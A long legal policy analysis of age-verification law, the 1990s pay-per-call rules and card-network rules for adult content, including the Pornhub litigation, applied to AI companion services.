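For more than thirty years, *Sable* seemed to mean that the government had to use the least restrictive effective method to keep minors away from sexual material that adults had a right to see. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) limited that reading. The case concerned a 2023 Texas law that requires a commercial website to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. A site that knowingly fails to do so faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access as a result.

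The justices upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age first, as they might have to in a shop. Because the law burdened adults only incidentally, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The state does not have to choose the least restrictive method.

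Thomas distinguished *Sable* because the 1988 law had banned indecent messages for adults as well as children. He grouped the Court's later internet cases with it and said the Court had never before decided which test applied to an age check. That is a fair description of *Sable*, but the Second Circuit had applied the stricter test to the FCC's age rules throughout the 1980s, and the FCC lost twice because it had not shown that its method was the least restrictive. A state defending a similar rule today would not have to show that. The trial judge in *Paxton* thought filtering software on children's devices would be a less restrictive option, but under the new test this was not enough to defeat the law.

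The decision leaves room for argument about services that are not mainly pornographic. In *Age Verification Ruling Tees Up Social Media Clash*, Riley reports that Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group, said broad age-check laws, including those proposed for app stores, would still be unconstitutional. Her group has an interest in that reading, but *Paxton* concerned material that a state may lawfully keep from minors, and much of what app stores distribute does not fall in that category. The one-third threshold in the Texas law would also be hard to apply to a companion service, because its software writes each conversation as the user chats.

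### What a card payment shows about age

The card defence was based on the existing practice of live sex lines, which already required customers to pay by card. The Second Circuit noted in 1984 that the defence therefore cost those sellers nothing extra. This made the rule easy to follow but did not show that it kept children out.

In 1991 the Ninth Circuit wrote that the FCC had assumed only people over 18 could get credit cards, access codes and descramblers. Neither that opinion nor *Sable* gave a figure for how many minors could use a card. The lack of evidence that children would evade the rules was a good reason to reject a total ban, but nobody had measured how often a card check would stop a child.

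Lenders open credit card accounts for adults, because they cannot easily enforce a debt against a minor. A successful payment is therefore fairly good evidence that an adult holds the account, but much weaker evidence that an adult is making the purchase. An American parent can add a teenager to an account as an authorised user, which gives the teenager their own card. A younger child can copy the number from a parent's card.

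In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled against a federal law that offered websites a similar card defence, noting that minors with their own credit cards could get past the check. *Paxton* applied a less strict legal test than that ruling, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains, but this did not make a card payment better evidence of age.

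Debit cards are even less reliable as proof of age, because banks issue them to teenagers. The FCC's telephone rule mentions only credit cards, but when Congress extended section 223 to the internet in 1996, it gave online senders a defence if they required a "verified credit card, debit account" or an adult code. The law does not define "verified", and a 16-year-old can have a genuine debit account. The defence matters less now that the online provisions cover only obscene material and child pornography.

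Ofcom, the British communications regulator, does distinguish between credit and debit cards. Its 2025 guidance on age checks lists credit cards among the methods that can be highly effective, because people in Britain must be 18 to get one. It does not accept a debit card payment as an age check, because children can have debit cards too. Sellers can usually tell the two apart by the first digits of the card number.

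Texas instead accepts government identification or a "commercially reasonable" method that relies on public or private transactional data, and the Supreme Court called both "plainly legitimate". At least 21 other states have similar laws. The Texas law does not name credit cards, so a site that relied on a card payment alone would have to argue that this was a reasonable way to establish a visitor's age. The Court's approval of transactional data in general does not settle whether a card payment is enough.

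Even a good card check works only at the moment of payment. The telephone rule required payment before the message, so a caller without a card heard nothing. On a companion app with a free tier, a card check at the subscription page would miss everyone who never subscribed. Subscriptions usually renew automatically after the first payment, and the card doesn't show who is using the account after that. To get the protection of the telephone rule, a service would have to ask for the card before the first sexual message, and it would lose the users who came because it was free.

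## The 900-number rules of 1992 to 1996

Section 223 covered only obscene and indecent messages, but callers to psychic, job and prize lines also ran up unexpected bills. Between 1991 and 1996, Congress and two federal agencies wrote a second set of rules for all pay-per-call services, which use 900 numbers and charge the caller more than the cost of the call. The new rules gave the person who received the phone bill a clear price and ways to block and dispute the calls, but did much less to establish who was calling.

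### Five layers of rules

A timeline in the FCC's *Pay-Per-Call Policy* dates the first of these rules to 26 September 1991, two days after Sprint announced that it would stop billing for most 900 numbers. The FCC's *Policies and Rules Governing Interstate Pay-Per-Call and Other Information Services* (2004), a notice that opened a review of the whole system, covers the later rules.

| Date | Measure | What it added |
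|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | FCC rules | An opening message giving the price, optional blocking, no loss of basic phone service over unpaid 900 charges |
| October 1992 | Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act | A basis in statute, limits on selling to children, a process for billing disputes |
| November 1993 | FTC's 900-Number Rule takes effect | Detailed standards for advertisements, opening messages and disputes |
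| February 1996 | Section 701 of the Telecommunications Act | Stricter conditions for charging people who call toll-free numbers |
| July 1996 | FCC order | FCC rules that carry out section 701, in force from 23 December 1996 |

Under the 1992 Act, the FCC regulated the phone carriers, while the FTC regulated the sellers' advertising and conduct, as well as the handling of billing disputes. The FTC normally has no power over common carriers, but the Act gave it authority over any carrier that sold pay-per-call services or billed for them.

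*47 USC 228* defines a pay-per-call service by three conditions: it sells recorded information or entertainment, live conversation, or something else for which the charge depends on completing the call; it costs more than the call itself; and callers reach it through a 900 number. The FCC then required any interstate service that met the first two conditions to use a 900 number. Because these services shared one prefix, callers could tell that they would pay extra, and a phone company could block all such services at once.

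The 1992 definition exempted services with a tariffed price, meaning a price in the public list that a carrier files with its regulator. It also exempted services sold by presubscription, in which the customer agrees to the seller's terms before using the service. Sellers who wanted to avoid the rules used both exemptions heavily.

### A ten-minute call at $4.99 a minute

Suppose an adult sees a television advertisement for a live psychic line at $4.99 a minute. According to the FTC staff guide *Complying with the 900-Number Rule* (2013), the advertisement must show the price next to the phone number, in characters at least half as large, for as long as the number is on the screen. If the line played a ten-minute recording, the advertisement would also have to give the full price of $49.90. A live conversation has no fixed length, so the per-minute rate is enough.

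When the caller dials, a free message names the company, describes the service, repeats the price and warns that anyone under 18 needs a parent or guardian's permission. A tone follows, and the caller has three seconds to hang up without paying. The seller can instead ask the caller to press a key to accept the charge. Regular callers may skip the message, but the seller must turn off that shortcut for at least 30 days after a price increase.

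Charges stop when the caller hangs up, but the FTC lets sellers round up to the next full minute. A caller who stays on for nine minutes and ten seconds pays for ten minutes, or $49.90.

The household could have blocked the call in advance. *Interstate Pay-Per-Call and Other Information Services* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires local phone companies to offer 900 blocking where technically feasible. Blocking is free for the first 60 days after a customer gets a new number, and the company may charge a reasonable one-time fee after that. Customers must ask in writing to have the block removed. Unless someone in the household requests blocking, the line stays open to 900 calls. The 1992 Act left section 223 in force, so a sex line that billed through the phone company still had to wait for the customer's written request.

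Under the 900-number rules, a phone bill lists a psychic call separately from local and long-distance charges. It shows the type of service, the amount charged, and the date, time and length of the call, and gives a toll-free number for questions. A parent can learn far more from this bill than from a card statement for an AI companion subscription, which need not describe the service or show when anyone used it.

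A customer who finds a mistake has 60 days from the date of the bill to report it. The billing company must acknowledge the complaint in writing within 40 days, unless it finishes its review sooner. The customer can withhold the disputed amount during the review. Errors include calls that nobody made from the customer's phone and charges above the price in the opening message, but not dissatisfaction with a psychic's advice.

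A customer who refuses to pay keeps their phone service, and the bill must include an explanation of this. The seller may still use a private debt collector. The carrier may block 900 calls over unpaid charges, but it may not block a particular programme on those grounds while the customer's complaint about it is pending.

Phone carriers also had to enforce these rules against sellers. A carrier that assigned a 900 number had to make compliance a term of its contract. If a programme broke the rules, the carrier gave the seller seven to 14 days to correct it and shut it down if the seller did not. Carriers also could not bill for a service that they knew, or should have known, was breaking the rules. In return, the law shielded them from penalties for merely carrying or billing a call, and from lawsuits over programmes they ended in good faith to comply with federal law. Carriers could recover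 their compliance costs from sellers but not from ordinary phone customers.

A phone company could manage this because anyone in its office could dial the number, listen for the price and the tone, and compare what they heard with the bill. The check did not depend on who normally called the line or what they talked about.

### When a child makes the call

If a 13-year-old makes the same call, the parent who gets the bill has a weaker case. FTC staff explain in their guide that a call from the customer's phone by an "unauthorized" person, such as a child, is not a billing error. The rule treats the call as genuine because someone made it from that line.

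A phone company could still forgive the $49.90, and the FCC let carriers set their own standards for doing so. They had to forgive or refund a charge only if a regulator, a court or their own investigation found that the service had violated federal rules. A parent could therefore insist on a refund if the carrier found that the seller had left out the opening message, but not just because a child had dialled. By contrast, a father whose child uses his credit card can dispute the payment as unauthorised.

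The 1992 Act's protections specific to minors are in the part that governs sellers, now *15 USC 5711*. Sellers may not direct a pay-per-call service, or an advertisement for one, at children under 12 unless the service is genuinely educational. Advertisements aimed mainly at people under 18 must state that callers need a parent's consent, and so must the opening message of the call.

The FTC turned these provisions into tests that a broadcaster or publisher could apply. If more than half of a programme's audience is under 12, a seller cannot advertise during it or immediately before or after it. If more than half is under 18, the advertisement must carry the notice about parental permission. If audience figures are inconclusive, the FTC considers where the advertisement appears and what it contains, such as cartoon characters, child stars, Santa and dinosaurs.

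Under the staff guide, a homework helpline with qualified staff, for example, might count as educational. A line where children listen to a cartoon character would not qualify just because the character recites some facts. The guide also rejects "must be 18 to call" as a substitute for the permission notice, because the notice is meant to tell teenagers to ask a parent.

All these provisions regulate marketing or require a warning, but none makes the seller check the caller's age or contact a parent. The rule also allows services aimed at teenagers. A seller that plays the required message complies even if a 13-year-old hears it and stays on the line.

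The warning also depends on price. A call that cannot cost more than $2 in total needs no opening message, so a line that charges 50 cents a minute and cuts callers off after four minutes can omit the notice about permission. This exemption makes sense in a rule meant to prevent large bills, but it would be a poor model for controlling what children hear, especially for companion services, where users can have long conversations for free.

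### What Congress changed in 1996

By 1994 the main trouble had moved to toll-free 800 numbers. The 1992 Act generally barred sellers from charging people for calling these numbers, but allowed charges under a presubscription agreement. The FTC's rule did not require that agreement to be in writing, and a seller could make it during an 800 call.

Some sellers used Automatic Number Identification, which shows the recipient of a call which line it came from. They treated whoever called as a subscriber and billed the owner of the line. The FCC's *Interstate Information Services* (1994) describes complaints that sellers did this without checking whether the person they billed had agreed to pay. Blocking 900 numbers did not prevent these charges, and customers could not block toll-free numbers.

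The FCC proposed that sellers get a written agreement from a "legally competent individual", unless the caller paid by credit or charge card. Carriers would have had to see evidence of the agreement before billing, and to address the bill to the person who had agreed. Before the FCC finished its work, Congress passed section 701 of the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996.

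Section 701 left sellers two main ways to charge for information on a toll-free call. The first was a written agreement, which could be electronic. It had to state the rate, the seller's name, address and ordinary business phone number, and how the customer would pay. The seller also had to promise notice of any price change at least one billing cycle ahead. Each subscriber received a PIN or similar code and had to use it to reach the service.

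The second way was to charge a card during the call, which required no written agreement. The seller first had to play a free message to give the price, ask for the card number and tell the caller when charges would begin.

Congress also barred sellers from charging toll-free callers for a transfer to a pay-per-call service, and it abolished the exemption for tariffed services. Carriers had to promptly investigate any complaint that a seller was breaking the toll-free rules. If a carrier found the complaint valid, it was allowed, but not required, to end the service unless the seller produced a proper written agreement. Carriers did have to shut down 900 programmes that stayed in breach.

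According to the Federal Register (1996), the FCC's July order copied the new provisions into its rules "virtually verbatim", and their purpose was to prevent abuses of toll-free numbers and tariffed services. Neither section 701 nor the FCC rules based on it mention children, parents or the caller's age. A separate provision of the same Act extended section 223 to the internet.

Some of the changes could have helped parents indirectly. A child who did not know the PIN could not charge calls to a parent's existing subscription. But a PIN shows only that the caller knows the code, and the law did not require the seller to check a new subscriber's age. Congress did not adopt the FCC's phrase about a legally competent individual. FTC staff considered a minor's agreement void in any case, which would help a parent contest a bill but would not stop the child's first call.

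For the card option, the FCC's earlier rule had accepted only credit and charge cards that came with federal dispute rights. After the 1996 order, the FCC's *Definitions* also accepted debit, prepaid and calling cards. This gave adults more ways to pay but made the payment worse evidence of age.

### Sellers move to toll-free and foreign numbers

The rules appear to have cleaned up 900 numbers. When the FTC reviewed its rule in 1997, phone companies, consumer groups and state officials said that complaints about 900 numbers had fallen sharply. Some of that improvement may have come from the worst sellers leaving. The FTC's *Pay-per-Call Rule* (1998), which proposed a much broader version of the rule, cites figures from the National Consumers League, a consumer group. Pay-per-call complaints fell to 16th place on the League's list in 1994, then rose back to 12th by 1996, when the League received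 three times as many complaints about 800 numbers as about 900 numbers.

Sellers could also avoid the rules by using foreign numbers. A caller dialed what looked like an ordinary long-distance number, often in the Caribbean, and the phone company charged its international rate. The foreign phone company then passed part of the money to the seller. Because the caller had formally paid only for the call, the service did not meet the definition of pay-per-call. The seller did not have to play a price message, a 900 block did not stop the call, and the customer could not use the dispute process for 900 charges. A customer who refused to pay could also lose phone service, because the charge looked like any other long-distance charge.

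The FTC sued over two such schemes. In *FTC v. Daniel Lubell*, it alleged that the defendants offered a free vacation sweepstakes and travel tips to lure people into unknowingly calling the Caribbean or Guyana. The FTC said the defendants claimed not to charge for the information while taking a share of the foreign phone company's revenue.

In the other case, *FTC v. Audiotex Connection*, the FTC alleged that the defendants distributed a program that disconnected a user's modem from the local internet provider and dialled a number in Moldova. Users did not know they were paying for an international call, and they had to turn off the computer to end it. The FTC obtained a temporary restraining order in February 1997.

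In both cases the agency relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which let it seek court orders and money for victims. Violations of the 900-Number Rule could also bring civil penalties of up to $11,000 each, so sellers who avoided 900 numbers escaped a serious deterrent as well as the rule's consumer protections.

The FCC tried to close this gap in July 1996 by proposing to treat any payment from a carrier to a seller as proof that the caller was paying for more than the call. This would have forced the service onto a 900 number. The FTC backed the idea in August, partly because parents could then block these services along with other 900 calls. Carriers and sellers later pointed out that phone companies also paid commissions to hotels, universities and airports for ordinary calls. In 2001 the FCC ruled that sharing revenue with a chat line did not by itself make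 a carrier's conduct unreasonable, and in 2004 it withdrew its earlier tentative conclusion.

Meanwhile, in 1998, the FTC had used its power under Section 701 to propose extending its own rule to all information and entertainment sold by phone, whatever number the customer dialled. The proposal also dealt with "cramming", the practice of putting unauthorised charges on phone bills. Sometimes the victim had not even made a call. If someone wrote a phone number on a sweepstakes form, a monthly fee could appear on the next bill for that number, even if it belonged to someone else.

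Billing aggregators made cramming possible. They contracted with local phone companies, converted sellers' charges into the right electronic format and passed the money back to the sellers. The FTC wanted to hold aggregators and phone companies liable when they billed charges they knew, or should have known, the customer had not authorised. If the customer could not have blocked the purchase in advance, the billing company would have to prove consent or drop the charge. The April 2013 staff guide still describes a rule limited to 900 numbers.

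Regulators and sellers disagreed about why the business had moved. Consumer groups and law enforcement officials said sellers could charge less on other numbers because they could collect illegitimate charges without facing chargebacks. Sellers blamed unpaid bills and the high fees that American carriers charged for 900 calls. Both explanations are plausible. Some sellers complained to the FCC that carriers repeatedly forgave the same customers' charges without blocking their lines. One commenter suggested copying the British practice of recording the caller's voice, which had reportedly reduced disputes.

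The timing does not suggest that the 1993 rules quickly drove sellers off 900 numbers. The FCC reported that the number of assigned 900 codes, each a block of phone numbers, peaked at 447 in 1999 and fell to 206 by the end of 2002. The decline came as carriers, including AT&T, were giving up 900 billing. But many numbers in the assigned blocks were never in use, so the peak is weak evidence that business grew until 1999.

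### Complaints in 2004

When the FCC reopened the subject in July 2004, it worried that even children could reach paid services in ways that blocking did not cover. It cited a father in Salt Lake City who had complained in June 2003 about a $289 bill for long-distance calls and asked how a parent could control such charges. He had blocked long-distance calls and refused to let his 12-year-old son use charge cards online, but a company had traced the family's phone number while the boy was on the internet and added the charges to the bill.

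Sellers who stayed on 900 numbers did not always keep children out either. In 2002 the FTC accused BTV Industries and several other defendants of emailing people, including children, to say they had won a PlayStation 2. According to the complaint, the defendants led those who responded to believe the connection was free, then connected them to an adult website through a 900 number at a high rate per minute.

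The FCC also asked for comments on whether its toll-free rules should explicitly protect the subscriber, a change it had already proposed in 1994. Most of the rules referred to "the calling party", but the subscriber received the bill and might not have made the call.

In roughly the first six months of 2004, the FCC received 4,933 complaints that mentioned toll-free numbers. It warned that some may not have been about problems with toll-free calls. A customer complaining about something else might have mentioned a company's 800 helpline. Over the same period, the agency counted at least 275 complaints that referred to 900 numbers and 265 about modems redirected to international numbers. The toll-free figure therefore doesn't show that toll-free fraud was 18 times as common as trouble with 900 numbers. None of the three counts shows how many complaints involved children.

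## Pornhub and the card networks' rules for adult content

Visa's and Mastercard's rules for adult websites mainly protect the people who appear in the videos, whereas the 900-number rules protected the person who received the phone bill. The networks tightened their rules after they cut off Pornhub in December 2020, and Visa now also applies its rules to AI-generated sexual content.

### The withdrawal from Pornhub

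In 2020 Pornhub was a free site where users could upload videos. Its owner, the Montreal company MindGeek, allegedly earned more than half its revenue from advertising, which it sold through its own platform, TrafficJunky. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss* (2022) summarises the lawsuit that made this allegation.

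Serena Fleites, who brought the suit, says she was 13 when a boyfriend pressured her into making a sexual video and posted it without her knowledge. It had 400,000 views by the time she found it. She wrote to MindGeek posing as her mother, and the company took a few weeks to remove the video. By then other users had downloaded it, and one copy they posted reached 2.7 million views. When she reported copies, MindGeek asked her for photographs to prove she was the child in them. Fleites also alleges that MindGeek never had more than about 30 contractors checking millions of daily uploads, and that it paid them bonuses based on how many videos they approved.

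PayPal stopped serving MindGeek in November 2019. Campaigners also wrote to Visa, which answered that a neutral stance under the law was "vital for the free flow of commerce". The card networks acted only after a December 2020 *New York Times* column by Nicholas Kristof, "The Children of Pornhub", which featured Fleites. MindGeek took down more than 10 million unverified videos, over 80% of the content on its sites, after Visa suspended business with the company.

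That number counts videos from uploaders MindGeek had not verified, so it does not show how many were illegal. Still, it shows how much more a payment firm could achieve than a victim like Fleites, who had spent years getting copies of her own video removed one at a time. But the column brought heavy publicity at the same time, so the card networks may not deserve all the credit.

The cut-off was also narrower than it sounded. According to the complaint, Visa later restored payments on MindGeek's paid premium sites and for advertising on all its sites. Advertisers could therefore use Visa cards for a time to buy ads on Pornhub, even though visitors could not use them to pay the site. Visa's chief executive said in *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (2022) that sites with user uploads had stayed suspended but cards still worked on studio sites with professional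 actors. Visa suspended TrafficJunky in August 2022, after losing a ruling in the Fleites case, and Mastercard did the same that year, according to Payments Dive.

A card network can therefore pressure a free service through its advertisers, provided they pay the service by card. It would have less influence over a companion app that shows ads from an outside advertising company, because the advertisers would pay that company instead.

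### Mastercard's 2021 requirements

Mastercard announced new rules for adult sites in April 2021. Writing for the company in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, Verdeschi (2021) explained that smartphones had made uploading easier than ever and that sites now needed "clear, unambiguous and documented consent". The rules took effect on 16 October, according to *Mastercard Adult Content Revisions*, a guide from the payment processor Corepay.

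Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), a site that lets outsiders upload or generate content must check each contributor's government identification and make sure that it belongs to them. It must also sign a contract with each contributor that requires them to verify the age and identity of everyone depicted and to keep those people's written consent to being depicted, to public distribution and, where the site offers downloads, to downloading. The site must review every upload before publishing it. It can offer live video only on a platform that it fully controls, where it can watch the stream and cut it off.

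Other duties apply to every adult seller, including studios that make their own films. A seller must resolve complaints within seven business days and remove illegal material immediately. Anyone depicted can ask for removal, and the seller must take the material down if it cannot establish that the person consented. If they disagree about whether the consent was legally void, the seller pays for a neutral body to decide. Sellers may not use marketing or search terms that suggest child abuse or a lack of consent.

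Under these rules, Fleites's boyfriend would have had to identify himself, and a reviewer would have had to watch the video of her before it appeared. When she complained, MindGeek would have had to establish her consent, instead of asking her to prove who she was. The rules are weaker on consent records, which the uploader keeps and has to produce only on request, so a dishonest uploader could claim to have them until somebody asked to see them.

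### Fleites v. MindGeek

Fleites sued in Los Angeles in June 2021 under a federal trafficking law that lets victims sue those who profit from a trafficking venture. Visa argued that it had not caused her injuries, because they depended entirely on other people's actions. Judge Carney rejected that argument in July 2022, reasoning that her case concerned the money MindGeek made from the videos after they were posted, and that Visa had allegedly taken part in that knowingly. Visa also said that banks stand between it and the sellers. Carney replied that Visa had submitted no evidence of this, while Fleites alleged that Visa had the final say over whether MindGeek could take its cards.

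Judge Wesley Hsu later took over the case and dismissed every claim against Visa in September 2025. Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the trafficking law now covers anyone who conspires to benefit from a trafficking venture. Hsu held that the change applied to Visa's earlier conduct, but he found nothing in the complaint to suggest that Visa knew of an unlawful aim, agreed to it and meant to further it. He ruled that Visa did not become a conspirator merely by continuing to process payments after receiving warnings.

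The plaintiffs, by then Fleites and the women in 14 related cases, filed new complaints in December 2025 alleging that Visa had agreed to help MindGeek make the illegal conduct on its sites less visible. According to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs say Visa and its member banks sometimes suggested changes to the words and descriptions attached to illegal content, and lifted payment restrictions despite clear signs of trafficking.

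On 9 July 2026 Hsu ruled that this was enough for the federal conspiracy claim to proceed. He wrote that Visa had "provided business advice to that merchant on how it might avoid regulatory scrutiny". *Court* (McGrady, 2026), a report for the adult-industry publication AVN, also quotes his finding that the alleged agreement "sufficiently demonstrates conspiracy". Hsu let a claim under California's unfair competition law proceed too, but permanently dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim.

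The order decides only that the plaintiffs may continue. At this stage a judge has to treat the facts alleged in a complaint as true, and Visa has not yet presented its evidence. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Visa knew what MindGeek was doing, that the two companies had an agreement, and that Visa meant to help. Visa has called the allegations repugnant and says they misrepresent its role. It asked Hsu to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers for making baseless claims, and he refused on 22 July. Both sides asked him to give Visa until 8 September to file its response.

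The allegation about wording could be hard to judge. Mastercard forbids search terms that suggest child abuse, so a network that tells a site to change its wording may simply be enforcing its rules. The same advice would look much worse if the site changed the words but left the illegal videos up. Judging the allegation requires evidence of which of these happened, if either did.

Eleven days after the Visa ruling, Hsu dismissed the claims against a group of MindGeek's lenders. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) concerns Colbeck Capital and related companies, which had arranged loans in 2011 and 2013 at more than 20% interest. The plaintiffs argued that Colbeck must have learned about the abuse while investigating the business. Hsu answered that conspiracy requires actual knowledge, and the plaintiffs had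 not identified any report that would have given Colbeck that knowledge. The loan contracts prohibited unlawful conduct, and the interest rate did not depend on what the sites showed. Colbeck's involvement had also ended by 2018, before PayPal withdrew and the *Times* column appeared.

Together, the rulings suggest that a payment firm runs little risk under this law if it provides a standard service on standard terms, even to a seller with a bad reputation. The risk grows when it makes special arrangements for one seller. Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026) likewise describes the surviving claim as one about preferential treatment. It would be sensible for a network to apply its rules uniformly, but some processors may find it easier to drop adult sellers altogether. The Riverfront Times article warns that this would hurt small, lawful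 creators most.

### How an adult seller gets and keeps a card account

The Visa Integrity Risk Program, which began in 2023, governs sellers whose business is legal but carries a high risk of illegal sales. Under Visa's guide from that year, an acquirer needs Visa's approval before it may solicit such a seller. The acquirer pays a non-refundable fee, undergoes a financial review and states in writing that it has not already been processing these sales. It needs separate approval for each category in the top risk tier, so an acquirer approved for dating sites must apply again for pornographic ones. Visa assesses the acquirer's controls at the start and periodically afterwards, and the acquirer must also assess them every year.

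The acquirer then investigates the seller and registers it and its web addresses before the first sale. For its own register, Mastercard asks who the main owners are, which businesses they were involved in before and exactly what customers will receive. An officer of the acquirer must certify the answers after a "diligent and good faith investigation".

Next, the acquirer assigns a merchant category code. Mastercard accepts either 5967 or 7841, the code for video rental. Every year after that, the acquirer certifies to Visa that the seller is following the rules and can block illegal transactions.

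Visa allows five business days to deal with a complaint and Mastercard seven, so a seller that takes both cards has to meet Visa's deadline. Mastercard also requires the seller to send its acquirer a monthly report listing every complaint, every item flagged as potentially illegal and what the seller did about each. If Mastercard asks, the acquirer must be able to provide a login that gives access to everything behind the paywall for up to seven days. Specialist firms carry out similar checks for acquirers. LegitScript's *Navigating Changes to Mastercard's Merchant Monitoring Program* (2025) advertises scans of a seller's site before its first transaction and monitoring of members-only areas, both of which it says Mastercard now requires.

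Mastercard fines the acquirer, not the seller, for failing to register an adult business. The first penalty is up to $10,000. If the acquirer still has not registered the seller ten days after a warning, it owes $5,000 a month for up to three months and $25,000 a month after that. An acquirer that went six months without registering the seller could owe $100,000 ($10,000 + 3 × $5,000 + 3 × $25,000).

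Mastercard also gives acquirers a financial reason to find illegal sales themselves. It may waive the whole penalty if the acquirer discovers the sales and they stop before Mastercard notices. If Mastercard finds the sales first and they stop within two business days, it may cut the penalty by 75% for an acquirer that has followed its full monitoring programme and by 25% for one that has not.

An acquirer that drops a seller for not complying must tell Visa immediately, and Visa can suspend an acquirer from the programme for poor supervision. *Visa's VIRP Puts Merchants in the Spotlight*, an article by Segpay, a processor for adult businesses, describes a European bank that did badly in a Visa audit. The bank then reviewed all its sellers again and closed many accounts.

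### Counting disputes

Visa has a separate programme that tracks fraud and disputes for all kinds of online sellers. Each month, Visa divides the combined number of reported frauds and disputes by the number of completed sales. Since 1 April 2026, a seller in the United States, Canada, the European Union or the Asia-Pacific region breaches the programme's limit when this ratio is at least 1.5%, down from 2.2%, and the month's reported frauds and disputes total at least 1,500.

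A companion service with 200,000 monthly charges would reach Visa's limit at 3,000 frauds and disputes. A service with 20,000 charges would reach 1.5% at 300, but it would not reach the limit until it had 1,500, or 7.5% of its sales. Its acquirer might step in sooner, since Visa also applies limits of 0.5% and 0.7% to an acquirer's combined online sales.

This programme could catch a service whose young users often pay with their parents' cards, as long as the parents notice and complain.

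### When a companion service needs the adult code

A companion service that sells a monthly plan on its website needs code 5967 if the plan's selling point is sexual chat or sexual images. Visa now requires that code for AI-generated adult content. Mastercard defines an adult sale broadly enough to include "subscription website access".

If the service sells friendly conversation for $9.99 and an adult upgrade for extra, it needs two codes. A seller's code normally reflects the business that brings in the most money, but Visa's 2025 coding manual requires a separate code for high-risk lines of business such as adult content. The upgrade would go under 5967 and the basic plan under an ordinary code, such as the one for apps.

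A single plan that includes both sexual and non-sexual chat is harder to classify, because there is no separate adult sale to label. Visa requires a site that offers online gambling to put all its sales under the gambling code, even if gambling is a sideline. The section of Visa's manual on sellers with several lines of business has no such rule for adult content, so the acquirer would have to decide whether sexual chat was a line of business or just a feature of the software.

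The same problem arises with a general chatbot that allows erotica for adults. Under the general rules, the company would use an ordinary software code if most people subscribe for other reasons, and 5967 for any adult feature it sells separately. This is an inference, since the rules do not mention chatbots. If Visa treated erotica as it treats online gambling, a single optional feature would put every subscription in the highest risk tier.

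All this applies only to sales on the service's own website, since the app store is the seller for in-app purchases.

### What records the service must keep

A companion service that offers only text and invented characters has no performers whose age and consent it must record, but it would still need a complaints process, monthly reports to its acquirer and a policy against trafficking.

If the service let users upload photographs or publish characters based on real people, Mastercard's rules would treat those users as content providers, and the service would also have to check their identification and review what they uploaded. The term may also cover other users, because Mastercard defines a content provider as someone who can "upload or generate" content. Read literally, this could include a subscriber who asks a companion for a sexual image, and the service would then have to check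 that subscriber's age. But the identification rule refers to "content uploads", and Mastercard seems to have had video sites in mind, so a companion service could reasonably argue that a private request to a chatbot is not an upload.

Rules about what a service's content shows also apply to invented characters. Visa bans the sale of material that depicts child sexual abuse or nonconsensual sex, and says the ban covers computer-generated content. LegitScript, which checks sellers for acquirers, goes further. Feebeck writes that the company flags fictional depictions of nonconsensual sex or bestiality as an elevated risk, and reports sellers that mainly offer such material as breaking Visa's rules. A companion service that advertises characters for those scenarios could therefore lose its card account. It is less clear how the ban applies to a written role-play that a user starts in private.

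### What the adult code adds to a $9.99 sale

According to Segpay, Visa raised its registration fee for these sellers from $500 to $950. It also added a charge of 0.1% plus 10 cents to each sale in the United States, or 0.1% plus 2 cents in the European Union and Britain. Segpay wrote this a little over a year after the 2023 launch, and Visa may have changed the amounts since.

On a $9.99 payment, 0.1% is one cent, so the extra charge is 11 cents in the United States. At the European rate, it would be 3 cents. The table adds the registration fee, assuming that the service pays it every year and that all its subscribers are Americans who pay monthly with Visa cards.

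| Subscribers | Payments a year | Charge per sale | Share of the $950 fee | Total extra cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,200 | $0.11 | $0.79 | $0.90 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | $0.11 | $0.08 | $0.19 |
| 10,000 | 120,000 | $0.11 | $0.01 | $0.12 |

Mastercard charges the acquirer $500 a year for each registered seller. If the acquirer passed this on in full, it would add about 4 cents per sale for a service with 1,000 subscribers who all used Mastercard.

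For all but the smallest services, these fees come to less than 2% of the price. They do not include whatever an acquirer charges for taking on a risky customer, which could be more. Some sellers do use the wrong code to hide what they sell. Even so, a service that avoids the adult code probably worries more about inspections and losing its account than about the networks' fees.

### Whether the networks check the user's age

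Mastercard's requirements for adult sites cover the ages of people depicted and people who upload, but not the ages of customers. For online gambling sites in the United States, Mastercard requires the acquirer registering the site to supply a certificate from an independent expert showing that the site has "effective age and location verification", with screenshots of the age check. Mastercard could require the same of adult sites or companion services, but has chosen not to.

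Visa's public rules instead require adult sellers to follow the law in both the buyer's and the seller's location. According to Segpay, Visa's programme specifically requires sites to obey any law that sets a minimum age for viewers and to check ages before giving access. Segpay adds that card companies had previously given little attention to viewers' ages, but that Visa now wants to know how sellers comply in states such as Texas, Louisiana and Utah.

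Visa's rule can make age-check laws more effective, because a site that ignores them risks losing its card payments as well as being fined. But the rule adds nothing where no such law applies to a service. The Texas law, for example, may not cover a companion service because of its one-third threshold.

The table shows how each rule would work if a 14-year-old used her own debit card to subscribe to a text-only companion service that had registered properly under 5967.

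| Rule | Whom it protects or checks | What it does for the 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Age and consent records | People depicted | Nothing, because the character is invented |
| Identification of contributors | People who upload content | Nothing, unless a private chat counts as contributing |
| Complaint deadlines | Anyone who reports illegal content | Helps only if she or someone else reports the chat |
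| Dispute monitoring | The cardholder | Nothing, because she agreed to the charge |
| Duty to follow local law | Users, where a law requires age checks | Helps only if such a law covers the service |

The child here is a customer of the service, which could comply with every rule in the table and still have sexual conversations with her. The networks designed their consent rules for cases like that of Fleites, where the child was in the video.

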